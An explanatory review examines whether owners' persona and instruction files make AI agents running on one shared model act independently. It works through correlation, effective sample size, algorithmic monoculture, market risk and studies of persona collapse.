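# Can per-user instructions make agents built on one AI model behave independently?

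## Many agents on one model, and how their correlation is measured

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions toward a goal over many steps, such as sending email, running code or placing orders. Most people who run agents rent or download a model from a company and add their own instructions, rather than training one themselves. Thousands of agents with different owners may therefore run on one *shared model*, meaning a single set of trained weights. The *user layer* is everything that differs between agents on that model (goals, settings, persona, memory, private files and tools).

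### What the agents share and what a user can change

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, and its makers then train it further on chosen examples and on people's rankings of its answers. As an agent runs, its weights stay the same but its context changes. The context is the text the model uses to produce its next words, and the prompt is the part of the context that somebody wrote as instructions. Anthropic likens the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, to a "working memory".

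At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws one at random. Two agents with the same weights and context can therefore give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are.

Random sampling is only a weak source of independence. Suppose a headline leads a model to sell with a probability of 80%. If 1,000 copies each make their own draw, nobody can predict what any single copy will do. But about 800 of them will sell, with a standard deviation of about 13, because the draws don't change the probability that all the copies share.

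On some of the newest models, users cannot adjust the randomness. According to AWS's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1*, customers who use that model through Amazon must set temperature, which controls randomness, to exactly 1.0 or leave it out. Under Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers omit temperature and two related settings for the model's successor. Users can still choose among five levels of effort, which control how deeply the model reasons, and write the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. So most of what distinguishes one owner's agent from another's is text.

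OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, keeps that text in a folder of plain files, which makes it easy to inspect. As OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes, `SOUL.md` holds the persona, which covers who the agent is, its tone and its boundaries. `USER.md` holds the owner's stable preferences, relationships and current projects. `AGENTS.md` holds the operating rules, and `MEMORY.md` holds lasting facts and decisions the agent has saved, with a separate log for each day. The program adds the main files to the context on every turn, as OpenClaw's *system prompt* describes, although `MEMORY.md` belongs only in the owner's private session, not in group chats.

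These files are small. `USER.md` has a budget of 4,000 characters, or a little over 1,100 tokens at Anthropic's rough rate of 3.5 characters per token, while Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens. But a small file can still have a large influence, since a single line such as "never sell at a loss" could determine what an agent does when prices fall.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory, divides the influence on an agent between the model provider and the agent's owner. The provider shapes the agent through training and system-level limits. The owner picks the model and sets the instruction files, tool permissions and deployment settings. The agents in the study could edit all of their own files, including their operating instructions, so two user layers that start out identical can diverge.

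### The question and its yardstick

For example, two people might own agents that run on the same model weights. One owner is retired, lives off a portfolio and has written a cautious persona. The other trades daily and has told the agent to look for quick gains. If both agents learn one morning that a central bank has raised interest rates, how similar will the agents' actions be?

Answering that takes a record of many events, not just one morning. The usual summary of such a record is the correlation, written ρ, which measures how closely the two agents' actions move together from event to event. At 1 they always move together, at 0 knowing one agent's action is no help in guessing the other's, and at −1 they always do the opposite. If each agent buys half the time and sells the other half, their actions match in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of events. Independent agents therefore match 50% of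 the time. At ρ = 0.1 they match 55% of the time, a difference that somebody watching the pair would hardly notice.

Across a large population the same 0.1 matters a great deal. Let N agents each have variance σ², and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains N terms of size σ², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average:

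(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent agents would have σ²/N. The effective number of agents, N_eff, is the number of independent agents whose average would be exactly as reliable:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

As N grows, N_eff approaches 1/ρ, because the N in the numerator and the N in the denominator cancel. *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a paper on groups of reasoning models, derives the same ceiling by assuming that every pair is equally correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples, and the broader point about correlated forecasts to Clemen and Winkler in 1986.

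With 1,000 agents and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 1,000 agents are equivalent to about 9.9 independent ones. At the same ρ, a million agents would be equivalent to about 10.

| ρ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In a market, the agents' combined trades matter. If 1,000 independent agents each buy or sell one share, the gap between buyers and sellers is typically about 32 shares. At ρ = 0.1 it is about 318, so the market has to absorb an imbalance ten times as large, even though each agent on its own behaves as before.

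People who mistake N for N_eff also become far too confident in their estimates. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language-model agent write up to 32 reports on one source, then pooled them as if they were independent. The range of estimates contained the truth 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32.

N_eff has limits too, because it depends only on ρ, and populations with the same ρ can behave quite differently. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models correlation by having all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and act independently otherwise. With 1,000 traders and ρ = 0.1, the gap is about 32 shares on roughly nine days in ten, and on the remaining days all 1,000 take the same side. If every agent instead leans slightly on the same signal every day, the gap is around 316 shares each day, and all 1,000 almost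 never take the same side. Both populations have the same ρ and an N_eff of 9.9, but the difference between them would matter a great deal to a supervisor worried about crashes.

Published values of ρ also measure different things. Many measure whether two agents are wrong on the same questions, which is hard to apply to trading because a trade often has no known right answer. Others are based on agreement. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), which applies Kish's formula to teams of agents, computes ρ from how often two agents give the same answer. On that scale, two agents guessing at random among four options would score about 0.25, although their correlation would be zero. Similarly, two agents that each sell on 80% of days, independently of each other and of the news, would agree on 68% of days but have a correlation of zero.

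A high ρ also does not prove that the shared weights cause the correlation, since some questions are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) compared copies of one model on tasks that require guessing what a teammate knows. The copies failed together far more often than independence would predict. But a statistical model based only on the difficulty of each teammate and the accuracy of each language model predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. To attribute the rest of the excess to the weights, an experimenter needs a comparison group of agents that run on different models and face the same questions.

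### Where the worry comes from

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that everybody relying on one algorithm can do harm even without a shock. The usual argument against such reliance is that a shared model works well in normal times but is dangerous in a shock, just as a single crop does well until a disease arrives that kills it.

Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but it produces the same ranking for both firms. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. In their small example, if one firm uses its own ranking and the other uses the algorithm, they hire B and A. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C.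 If B is actually better than C, the two firms together do worse when both use the algorithm.

Under the theorem's two conditions on ranking errors, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if neither used it. The proof depends on the firm that hires second. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm gets the runner-up and cannot correct the ranking's mistakes, whereas a separate ranking would give it an independent assessment of the candidates. One of the conditions guarantees that, at equal accuracy, the independent assessment is worth more.

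At some level of accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm expects the same result from the algorithm as from its own evaluator. That result is worse than the firm would get if the algorithm didn't exist, because its rival would then choose less accurately and leave better candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms adopt it, and both are worse off than they would be without it.

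*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a later paper by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), limits how much worse the outcome can be (this Kleinberg is Robert; the 2021 paper is by Jon). It allows any number of firms and any number of sources of advice, and proves that when each firm chooses selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best that any choice of advice could achieve. They call this "a rather reassuring answer", though a loss of up to half is not obviously reassuring to everyone. The proof assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, and the guarantee disappears if a source can break that rule without limit. Neither this result nor the 2021 one carries over directly to trading, where the damage comes from orders that move a price and not from two firms wanting the same person.

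Correlated errors make second chances less useful. Someone rejected by one bank can apply to another, but Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) note in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that if both banks use models with the same blind spot, several tries may amount to little more than one. They separate two causes of error. Sometimes a learning algorithm fails because of its own random choices, and rerunning it with fresh randomness helps. Rerunning it won't help much when the data contain nothing about people like the applicant. The paper is about training, not agents, but the random draws described earlier seem to work the same way, since a fresh draw can replace an agent's unlucky answer but cannot supply information missing from the model's weights.

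### Wording, decisions and timing

Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who studies a varied population to specify which component varies (*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*). This advice is needed for agents on a shared model because discussions of whether they are "all the same" don't distinguish between how they write, what they decide and when they act.

Wording is the easiest to change and to measure. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for a week and varied one part of the configuration at a time. Four agents ran on the same model and differed only in their persona file, `SOUL.md`. The one with an oracle's persona averaged 9 words per post or comment, and the one instructed to explain things averaged 261.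 Changing the model while keeping the files the same made much less difference, with averages between 92 and 216 words. The persona file therefore affected length more than the model did, though with only one agent per configuration, we can't tell how much two agents with the same file would have differed. Wilson and colleagues also counted questions, hedges, phrases of disagreement and the forums in which each agent posted. Apart from the choice of forum, none of these is a decision, so two agents could differ on them and still sell the same share on the same day.

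Software that looks for duplicates has the same problem. Bara tested a tool that groups similar reports to estimate how many separate sources are behind them. A change in how the reports were presented shifted the tool's count by 1.4 groups on average, while a fourfold change in the real number of sources shifted it by 0.04.

Even when agents make different decisions, the variety may not help. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that thirty agents solving open-ended arithmetic problems, without seeing one another's answers, showed about as much variety as six independent agents. Much of that variety consisted of different wrong numbers. Judged by which problems they got right, the same teams hit a hard ceiling because their agents tended to fail on the same problems. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) concludes that scattered wrong answers do little damage in a group vote, since a correct minority can still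 be the largest bloc, and calls N_eff only "the simplest null model" for such tasks. In a market, the direction of the error matters most, because two agents' errors in judging a share cancel out if they are in opposite directions and add up if they are in the same direction.

When agents act depends mostly on things outside the model's weights. Shapira and colleagues describe how an OpenClaw agent wakes every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and how owners can also schedule jobs for a set time, such as a briefing at 7 AM. Agents with staggered wake times would spread the same decision over 30 minutes, while agents with a job at 7 AM would all act at once, even if they ran on unrelated models. In the laboratory, however, the timers often failed to fire, and people started most of the actions. The correlation a researcher reports therefore also depends on the time interval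 used to measure it. Two agents that sell at 9:31 and 15:50 look identical in daily data but unrelated in minute-by-minute data, which is what matters in a crash.

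## How user instructions, shared inputs and shared weights combine

Two owners' agents can differ in what they usually do, or in how they react when something happens. Only the second kind of difference changes how much a market moves on news, and one equation is enough to separate them:

a_i = α_i + β_i × s + ε_i

Here a_i is the action of agent i on one occasion, for example the number of shares it buys (a negative number is a sale). The common input s is news that reaches every agent, on a scale where zero is an ordinary day. The agent's *level difference*, α_i, is what it tends to do on such a day. Its *shock response*, β_i, is how many more shares it buys for each unit of good news. The last term, ε_i, is noise from whatever affects only that agent on that occasion, such as random token sampling or a private message from its owner.

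Economists have long used the same equation for stock returns. In William Sharpe's single-index model, s is the return on a market index and β is a stock's sensitivity to it. The model's assumptions, listed in Zivot's *Single Index Model* (2014), are that α and β stay constant over time and that the noise terms are unrelated to the index and to one another. The first assumption is doubtful for agents, since the OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own instructions.

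### Levels and responses

Suppose the retired owner's agent sells three shares on an ordinary day, the day trader's agent buys three, and both have a β of 1. After bad news of s = −1, the first sells four and the second buys two. Each agent's net purchases have fallen by one share, as they would have if the owners had written identical instructions, even though an observer would see one agent selling and the other buying.

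To see what happens in a large population, pick two agents at random and multiply their actions on the same event. The product has nine terms. If owners choose their settings independently of one another, and we measure levels from their average, then α_i × α_j averages out to zero. So does every term that contains a single s, because good and bad news balance over time, and every term that contains noise. Only β_i × β_j × s² is left, which gives

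Cov(a_i, a_j) = β̄² × Var(s)

where β̄ is the mean shock response. The average action of N agents is ᾱ + β̄s + ε̄. The noise in it has variance Var(ε)/N, which vanishes as N grows. The average level ᾱ doesn't vanish, but it is a constant, so it stays where it is when the news arrives. The movement that remains is β̄s, and its variance is again β̄² × Var(s).

Suppose every β is 1, and s and the noise each have a variance of 1. Each agent's action then has a variance of 2, and two agents' actions have a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 0.5. If level differences between owners add a variance of 8, the variance of each action rises to 10, the covariance stays at 1, and the correlation falls to 0.1. The ceiling on N_eff rises from 2 to 10, but the average action still moves one for one with every headline.

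The 0.1 is a pooled correlation, computed over all agents and events together, so a lasting difference between two agents counts as variety. Following each pair from event to event would still give a correlation of 0.5, because constant differences don't affect a correlation over time. N_eff is also correct here, but it compares the average with a single agent, whose action now has five times the variance. The movement of the whole population depends on the correlation times the variance, which is 1 in both cases (0.5 × 2 and 0.1 × 10).

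So instructions affect the collective movement only if they change β. If a third of owners tell their agents to ignore the news, β̄ falls to 2/3 and the variance of the average response falls to 4/9. If half the owners tell their agents to do the opposite of everyone else, β̄ is zero and the average hardly moves, although each agent trades as much as before.

| Shock responses | ρ, equal levels | ρ, levels with variance 8 | Variance of the average response |
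|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Half 0.5, half 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 1 |
| A third 0, the rest 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| A third 3, the rest 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2.78 |
| Half 1, half −1 | 0 | 0 | About 0 |

Variety in β does not by itself reduce the variance of the average response. When half the agents respond at 0.5 and half at 1.5, the average response is the same as if everyone responded at 1. Users can also increase the variance. If a third of them write instructions that triple the response, such as a rule to sell hard on bad news, the variance of the average nearly triples. In a market, the average must also be weighted by money rather than by number of agents. If the third who ignore the news hold only 5% of the money, the variance falls to 0.90 instead of 0.44.

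A single ρ is misleading for the last row. With equal levels, two agents on the same side of this population have a correlation of 0.5 and two on opposite sides have −0.5, which average to zero.

The equation assumes that agents adjust their trades by degrees, but many trades are all or nothing, and for those the levels matter. Suppose an agent sells everything whenever α_i + s falls below −2, and ignore the noise. If every α is zero, a headline of −1.9 leads to no sales and a headline of −2.1 makes everyone sell. If the levels instead follow a bell curve with a variance of 8, about 24% of agents sell on an ordinary day, 50% after a headline of −2 and 76% after −4. The differences in level now act like differences in response, so sales rise gradually as headlines get worse. But a headline of −10 still makes 99.8% of agents sell. Wang and Saxena (2026) found such all-or-nothing selling in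 *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, where three language models each sold a whole position after one fake headline.

### Do instructions change levels or responses?

Experiments often measure levels well but responses badly. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, Nakajima (2026) gave GPT-4.1 sixteen one-sentence personas, which combined two age bands with traits such as patient or impulsive. The personas played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Their levels of cooperation clearly differed. Differences between personas accounted for 63% to 71% of the variation in cooperation under one set of statistical assumptions, and 47% to 53% under another.

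Nakajima also raised the chance that the game would continue from 10% to 90% for all sixteen personas. Cooperation rose by about 8 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from about −17 to +33. With six games per persona in each condition, the experiment couldn't show whether the personas responded strongly, weakly or not at all. Without any persona, one change to the wording and position of a sentence in the instructions raised cooperation from 0 out of 40 to 37 out of 40. To predict how agents with different personas would respond to the same headline, we would need to know how much a persona would dampen such a response to shared text.

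Simulations of survey respondents have the same gap. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) compared simulated people with 59,508 real respondents in 62 countries, across 11 interventions. How well the simulation matched the pattern of people's answers was only weakly related to how well it matched the interventions' effects. A population of personas can therefore give realistically varied answers at one point in time and still respond wrongly to news.

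A persona can change β, though. In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 forecast growth, either as a 35-year-old managing a household's finances or as the CEO of a firm. Each forecast started from an expectation of 3%. The model then read two pieces of news, one about the household's income or the firm's performance and one about national GDP, each reporting a 5% rise or a 5% fall. Every combination was run 30 times. The GDP news is a common input, and Wang and Liu report that the models gave it significantly more weight under the CEO persona.

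By our calculation from the published averages, GPT-4o moved its forecast by 0.54 points for each percentage point of GDP news when acting as a household and by 0.60 when acting as a CEO. DeepSeek-V3 moved by 0.39 and 0.48. Gemini 1.5 responded slightly more as a household (0.65) than as a CEO (0.61). All six responses have the same sign. On GPT-4o, a population of half households and half CEOs would have an average response of 0.57, and the variance of its collective movement would be only about 10% lower than that of CEOs alone. Switching between DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini changed the response more than switching personas did.

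Even the small effect may come only partly from the persona, since households forecast their income while CEOs forecast their profits. But both personas included a line about paying close attention to national economic news, so an owner who wrote "ignore the economy" might well get a much larger change in β.

### The part that more agents can't remove

So far all the common movement has come from s, but agents can also move together for reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of the news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, separate the two. Take a share whose true value is $120 and whose price is $100. Part of each agent's action is proportional to the $20 gap, and this *corrective* part pushes the price toward the value. The rest, written r, is what the gap doesn't explain, such as a reaction to a recent trend or to a story in the press.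 If r has variance σ² and the average correlation between two agents' r is ρ, the average of r over N agents has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the variance formula behind N_eff, rearranged. Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second, which Ross and colleagues call the floor.

They then split r into three components: one shared by agents in the same model family, with variance A; one shared by all agents, with variance P; and one private to each agent, with variance X. Two agents from the same family have a correlation of (A + P)/(A + P + X), and two from different families have a correlation of P/(A + P + X). With A = 3, P = 1 and X = 6, the correlations are 0.4 and 0.1. In a large population built on one family, the variance of the agents' average can't fall below A + P = 4. Splitting the population equally between two families lowers this floor to A/2 + P = 2.5, and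 ten families lower it to 1.3. Adding more families can't bring it below P = 1, because all agents still share that component.

Ross and colleagues give the user layer no term of its own. Private files and an unusual persona seem to belong in the private component, which averages out. But adding private variety has the same weakness as adding level differences, because it lowers the correlation by raising X without lowering the floor of A + P. Parts of a user layer can also be shared. If ten thousand owners copy the same popular instruction file, their agents share a component that is unrelated to the weights and remains when they switch to another model.

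Users could lower the floor by changing how strongly the shared components affect their agents. The equations of Ross and colleagues apply the shared components in full to every agent, but they could easily include separate multipliers for each agent, just as each has its own β. If the average multiplier is b on the family component and c on the everyone component, the floor becomes b²A + c²P. If all owners used an instruction that halved the influence of a model's habits, that family's contribution to the floor would fall to a quarter of its previous size.

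Ross and colleagues attribute the everyone component in their simulated market mainly to identical starting portfolios. All agents began with the same cash and shares, so they hit their limits at about the same time whatever model they ran on. Real owners have different amounts of money and different holdings, so this part of the floor should shrink in a real population even if no one writes any instructions.

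Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, do include multipliers, in a model of harm. Each agent's harm is a common shock, such as a bad model update, times the agent's loading (its sensitivity to that shock), plus a private term. As the fleet grows, the private terms converge to their average, but the shock remains, multiplied by the mean loading. They note that bank regulators know this result from the loan models of Vasicek and Gordy, where a bank can reduce its risk by lending to many borrowers but can't remove the risk of a recession that way. Both work for the Federal Reserve, though the paper gives only their own views.

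The size of the shock's effect depends on which days are included in the average. Suppose a shock of 100 strikes on 1% of days, every loading is 1 and the private terms average zero. The average daily harm per agent is only 1. But over the worst 5% of days, the measure Nagaraj and Lee use, it is 100 × 0.01/0.05 = 20, however many agents there are. Halving the mean loading would reduce this to 10. Nobody knows what the loadings are in practice, and Nagaraj and Lee describe estimating them as the central open problem. All of this assumes that agents ignore one another, but the paper proves that agents with nothing else in common can still develop a common factor if they defer to one another more under stress.

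Ross and colleagues measured a floor for seven language models that each responded to 64 trading scenarios. A single model's r had a variance of 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 and an N_eff of about 2. More capable models were more correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, and they conclude that buying from more providers doesn't address the main cause. That conclusion seems too strong for this evidence, because the models they list come from four companies with two each, so at most four of the 21 pairs shared a provider, and no pair shared weights. They also averaged five answers per scenario, which removes some of the random noise that would separate two real agents.

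Another problem with the 0.48 correlation is that the calculation subtracts only each model's response to the gap, although the scenarios also varied the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. If all seven models sensibly bought less when volatility was high, that shared response would count as correlated residual behaviour. Subtracting the response to volatility too would probably lower the correlation.

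### Agreement compared with what?

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that anyone who measures excess agreement has to make this kind of choice. "Too much" agreement means more than independent models would show, so the analyst has to decide what independent models would do. A common baseline uses only accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p and q, they should both be right or both be wrong on a fraction pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of questions.

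Now suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones right. Overall accuracy is 60%, so the baseline predicts that the two models will match on 52% of questions. Even if they are independent on each question, they will match on 76.5%, with a correlation of 0.51. Difficulty acts here like the common input s. Whether the 0.51 counts as monoculture depends on whether the analyst thinks a shared response to difficulty needs explaining.

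Jo and colleagues tested how much question difficulty affects the measured correlations between models. They used two public collections of exam results, one with 72 language models and 14,042 questions and the other with 451 models and 11,994 questions. They applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Two published baselines without difficulty, and a third of their own, left strong positive correlations between models. Adding difficulty shrank these correlations substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

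The second experiment in the paper suggests that the models were not independent. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared. As they added other companies' models to the same analysis, correlation among the OpenAI models emerged. They write that "measuring monoculture is hard precisely when monoculture exists." Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' answers, so if every model in the sample shares a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and only a model without the blind spot can reveal that they aren't.

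That result complicates research on user layers, because a study that runs many personas on one model has nothing outside that model to compare them with. If all its agents sell after a certain kind of headline, the headline may be alarming or the model may tend to overreact, and the data can't distinguish the two.

A more sophisticated baseline won't solve the problem either. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline makes the models look independent. They group the questions by exactly which models got them right. Within each group, each model is either always right or always wrong, so no correlation remains. As they increased the number of ability dimensions in their statistical model, up to 64, the unexplained correlation fell toward zero.

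Jo and colleagues advise choosing baselines on theoretical grounds before looking at the results, sampling varied models and questions, and reporting whether the conclusion holds under a different baseline. If it doesn't, they suggest looking for the cause. In the larger collection, the models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who built the models than to what the models were good at. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture. They leave the question open for the smaller collection.

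For agents with different owners, the theory suggests two comparisons. To isolate the effect of the shared weights, researchers can compare the agents' average response with that of a group that has the same user layers but runs on other models. To find out what the owners contribute, they can keep the model and replace the varied user layers with copies of one of them. A supervisor who only wants to know how far prices will fall needs neither comparison, since the total response matters whatever its cause.

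Agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because the agents may all be correct, as when they all sell a company's shares after its accounts turn out to be false. Kim and colleagues' baseline, one of those that Jo and colleagues re-examined, allows for this by counting only the questions that both models get wrong. If a question has four options, two models that choose at random among the three wrong answers should agree a third of the time, and only a higher rate counts as excess. Ross and colleagues instead subtract the corrective part of the agreement. In their simulated market, agents that acted alike brought the price closer to its true value as long as their information was accurate.

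Even agents that trade in the right direction can trade too much. In the equations of Ross and colleagues, the price changes each round by the agents' average action. If the agents trade only on the gap between the price and its true value, with an average response of λ, the gap after each round is (1 − λ) times the old one. At λ = 0.5 the gap halves every round, and at λ = 1 it closes in one round. At λ = 1.5 the price overshoots by less each round and settles at its true value. At λ = 2.5 every agent still trades in the right direction in every round, but the price ends each round 1.5 times as far from its true value as it began.

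## What assigned personas change and what they leave alike

A persona can make agents more independent only if it changes something they would otherwise do alike, so it helps to know how alike they are without one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings in pairs. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings don't distinguish the two answers, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

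When one model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. Switching models helped little, because answers from two different models still had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models asked to write a motto for a page about wealth and self-help produced the same nine words, starting with "Empower Your Journey".

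The models do repeat ideas, but a good part of the 0.8 similarity comes simply from answering the same question. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got almost the same within-model average (0.805) from 15 newer models, but they object to the comparison with random pairs. Any two answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever writes them. They prefer a comparison with pairs of answers to the same request that contain different ideas, such as one metaphor that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

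Counts of ideas are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from their 15 models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. Nobody knows how often people would choose the river today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers but left it out because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

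They also tried a persona, a poet known for startling images and a dislike of clichés. Across 12 topics, the answers spread over about 120 effective dimensions of the embedding instead of 44. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Every answer in that condition used the same poet persona, so we can't tell from this result what happens when each owner writes a different one.

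### When personas make a large difference

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate and high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model described a working day and filled in an ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 for the three personas, and 14.7 for models without a persona. Across 3,473 conversations, persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores and the choice of model for 0.3%. When three language models rated the descriptions of the working day without seeing the personas, persona still accounted for 89.5% of the variance in their ratings.

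The persona described how severe the symptoms were, and the questionnaire asked about the same symptoms, so the result doesn't show that the user layer matters 300 times as much as the weights. The percentage also depends on how far apart the researchers set the personas. If the personas' averages had differed by a tenth as much, with everything else the same, persona would have explained about 11% of the variance. These are differences in level, and the experiment had no common input that the personas could have reacted to differently.

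Even the level of a trait set by a persona can fade during a conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran conversations of 18 turns, in which the self-reported scores hardly changed, but the raters' scores fell between turns 6 and 18, by 3.5 points for the high-ADHD persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. The high-ADHD persona's score fell by 5.5 points on GPT 5.1 and 1.6 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An owner who checks on an agent by asking it to describe itself would miss this decline.

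Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?*, studied agents' behavior rather than their self-descriptions. They simulated ten fans chatting during a recorded performance by the group LOONA. Without personas, every agent wrote about 32 messages per session, the maximum. At one point all ten posted "orbits assemble" at the same time (Orbits are LOONA's fans), copying an example in their prompt. Personas ended these bursts of duplicates, and individual agents averaged from 9 to 32 messages per session.

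This is good evidence that personas can stop agents from behaving identically, but a single call to the model produced all ten agents' messages, so each message could depend on the ones before it. Agents with different owners don't have this help in avoiding duplicates. Kim and colleagues also used a higher temperature without personas (1.2) than with them (0.7). This strengthens the result, because the higher temperature should have made the agents without personas more varied, yet they were less varied.

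### A thousand personas on one model

Researchers can check each difference among three or ten personas by hand. A large population is a harder problem because its members should differ from one another in as many ways as people do. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, political ideology, hobbies and medical history. Eight models took on each persona, answered a 44-question personality test, rated 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale and introduced themselves. The researchers also had 2,058 Americans' answers to the personality test.

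Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and a population is a cloud of such points. Xiao and colleagues call it *persona collapse* when different personas end up with similar behaviour, and they use three measures to describe the cloud:

- **Coverage** is the share of human variety that the personas reach. Around each human point they draw a sphere just large enough to include a fixed number of that person's nearest human neighbours. Coverage is the fraction of these spheres that contain at least one persona.
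- **Uniformity** is how evenly the personas are spread. Let P be the total distance from randomly chosen locations to the nearest persona, and A the total distance from the same number of personas to their own nearest neighbours. The Hopkins statistic is H = P/(P + A). If the personas are scattered at random, P and A are about equal and H is 0.5. If they huddle in a few clusters, each persona has a close neighbour but most random locations are far from everyone, so H approaches 1.
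- **Complexity** is the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. On a line, doubling the radius of a search doubles the number of neighbours found. On a plane it gives four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many, so the rate of growth reveals d.

The measures have to be used together. A single line winding through the cloud of human data points can pass through most of the spheres and score 0.89 for coverage, even though its complexity is only 1.

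| Personality test | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, a version of Llama further trained for role-play, chose the middle option 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's coverage shows that almost none of its personas answered like anyone in the human sample, even though its scores on the last two measures look excellent.

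Adding more personas didn't close the gap. Xiao and colleagues drew samples of 50 to 1,100 personas. As the samples grew, the models' coverage and complexity rose slowly and stayed far below those of human samples, which reached their final values quickly.

The models followed the personas in a sense. Each persona specified a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait, and on Qwen3-32B these levels had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the test scores. But the high and low groups differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average, whereas psychologists call a difference of 2 "huge". The test measures five traits, and six of the eight models had a complexity between 4.6 and 6.8. These models may have answered the 44 questions mostly by looking up the five assigned levels and made little use of the personas' other attributes.

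The personas did not contain answers to the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B gave the same rating under all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 items, and on average it used the equivalent of 1.2 of the five options. Other models varied more, but apparently not because of their personas' politics. CoSER-Llama-8B used the equivalent of 4.3 options, but political ideology explained only 0.3% of the variance in its moral ratings, and at most 0.5% in any model's.

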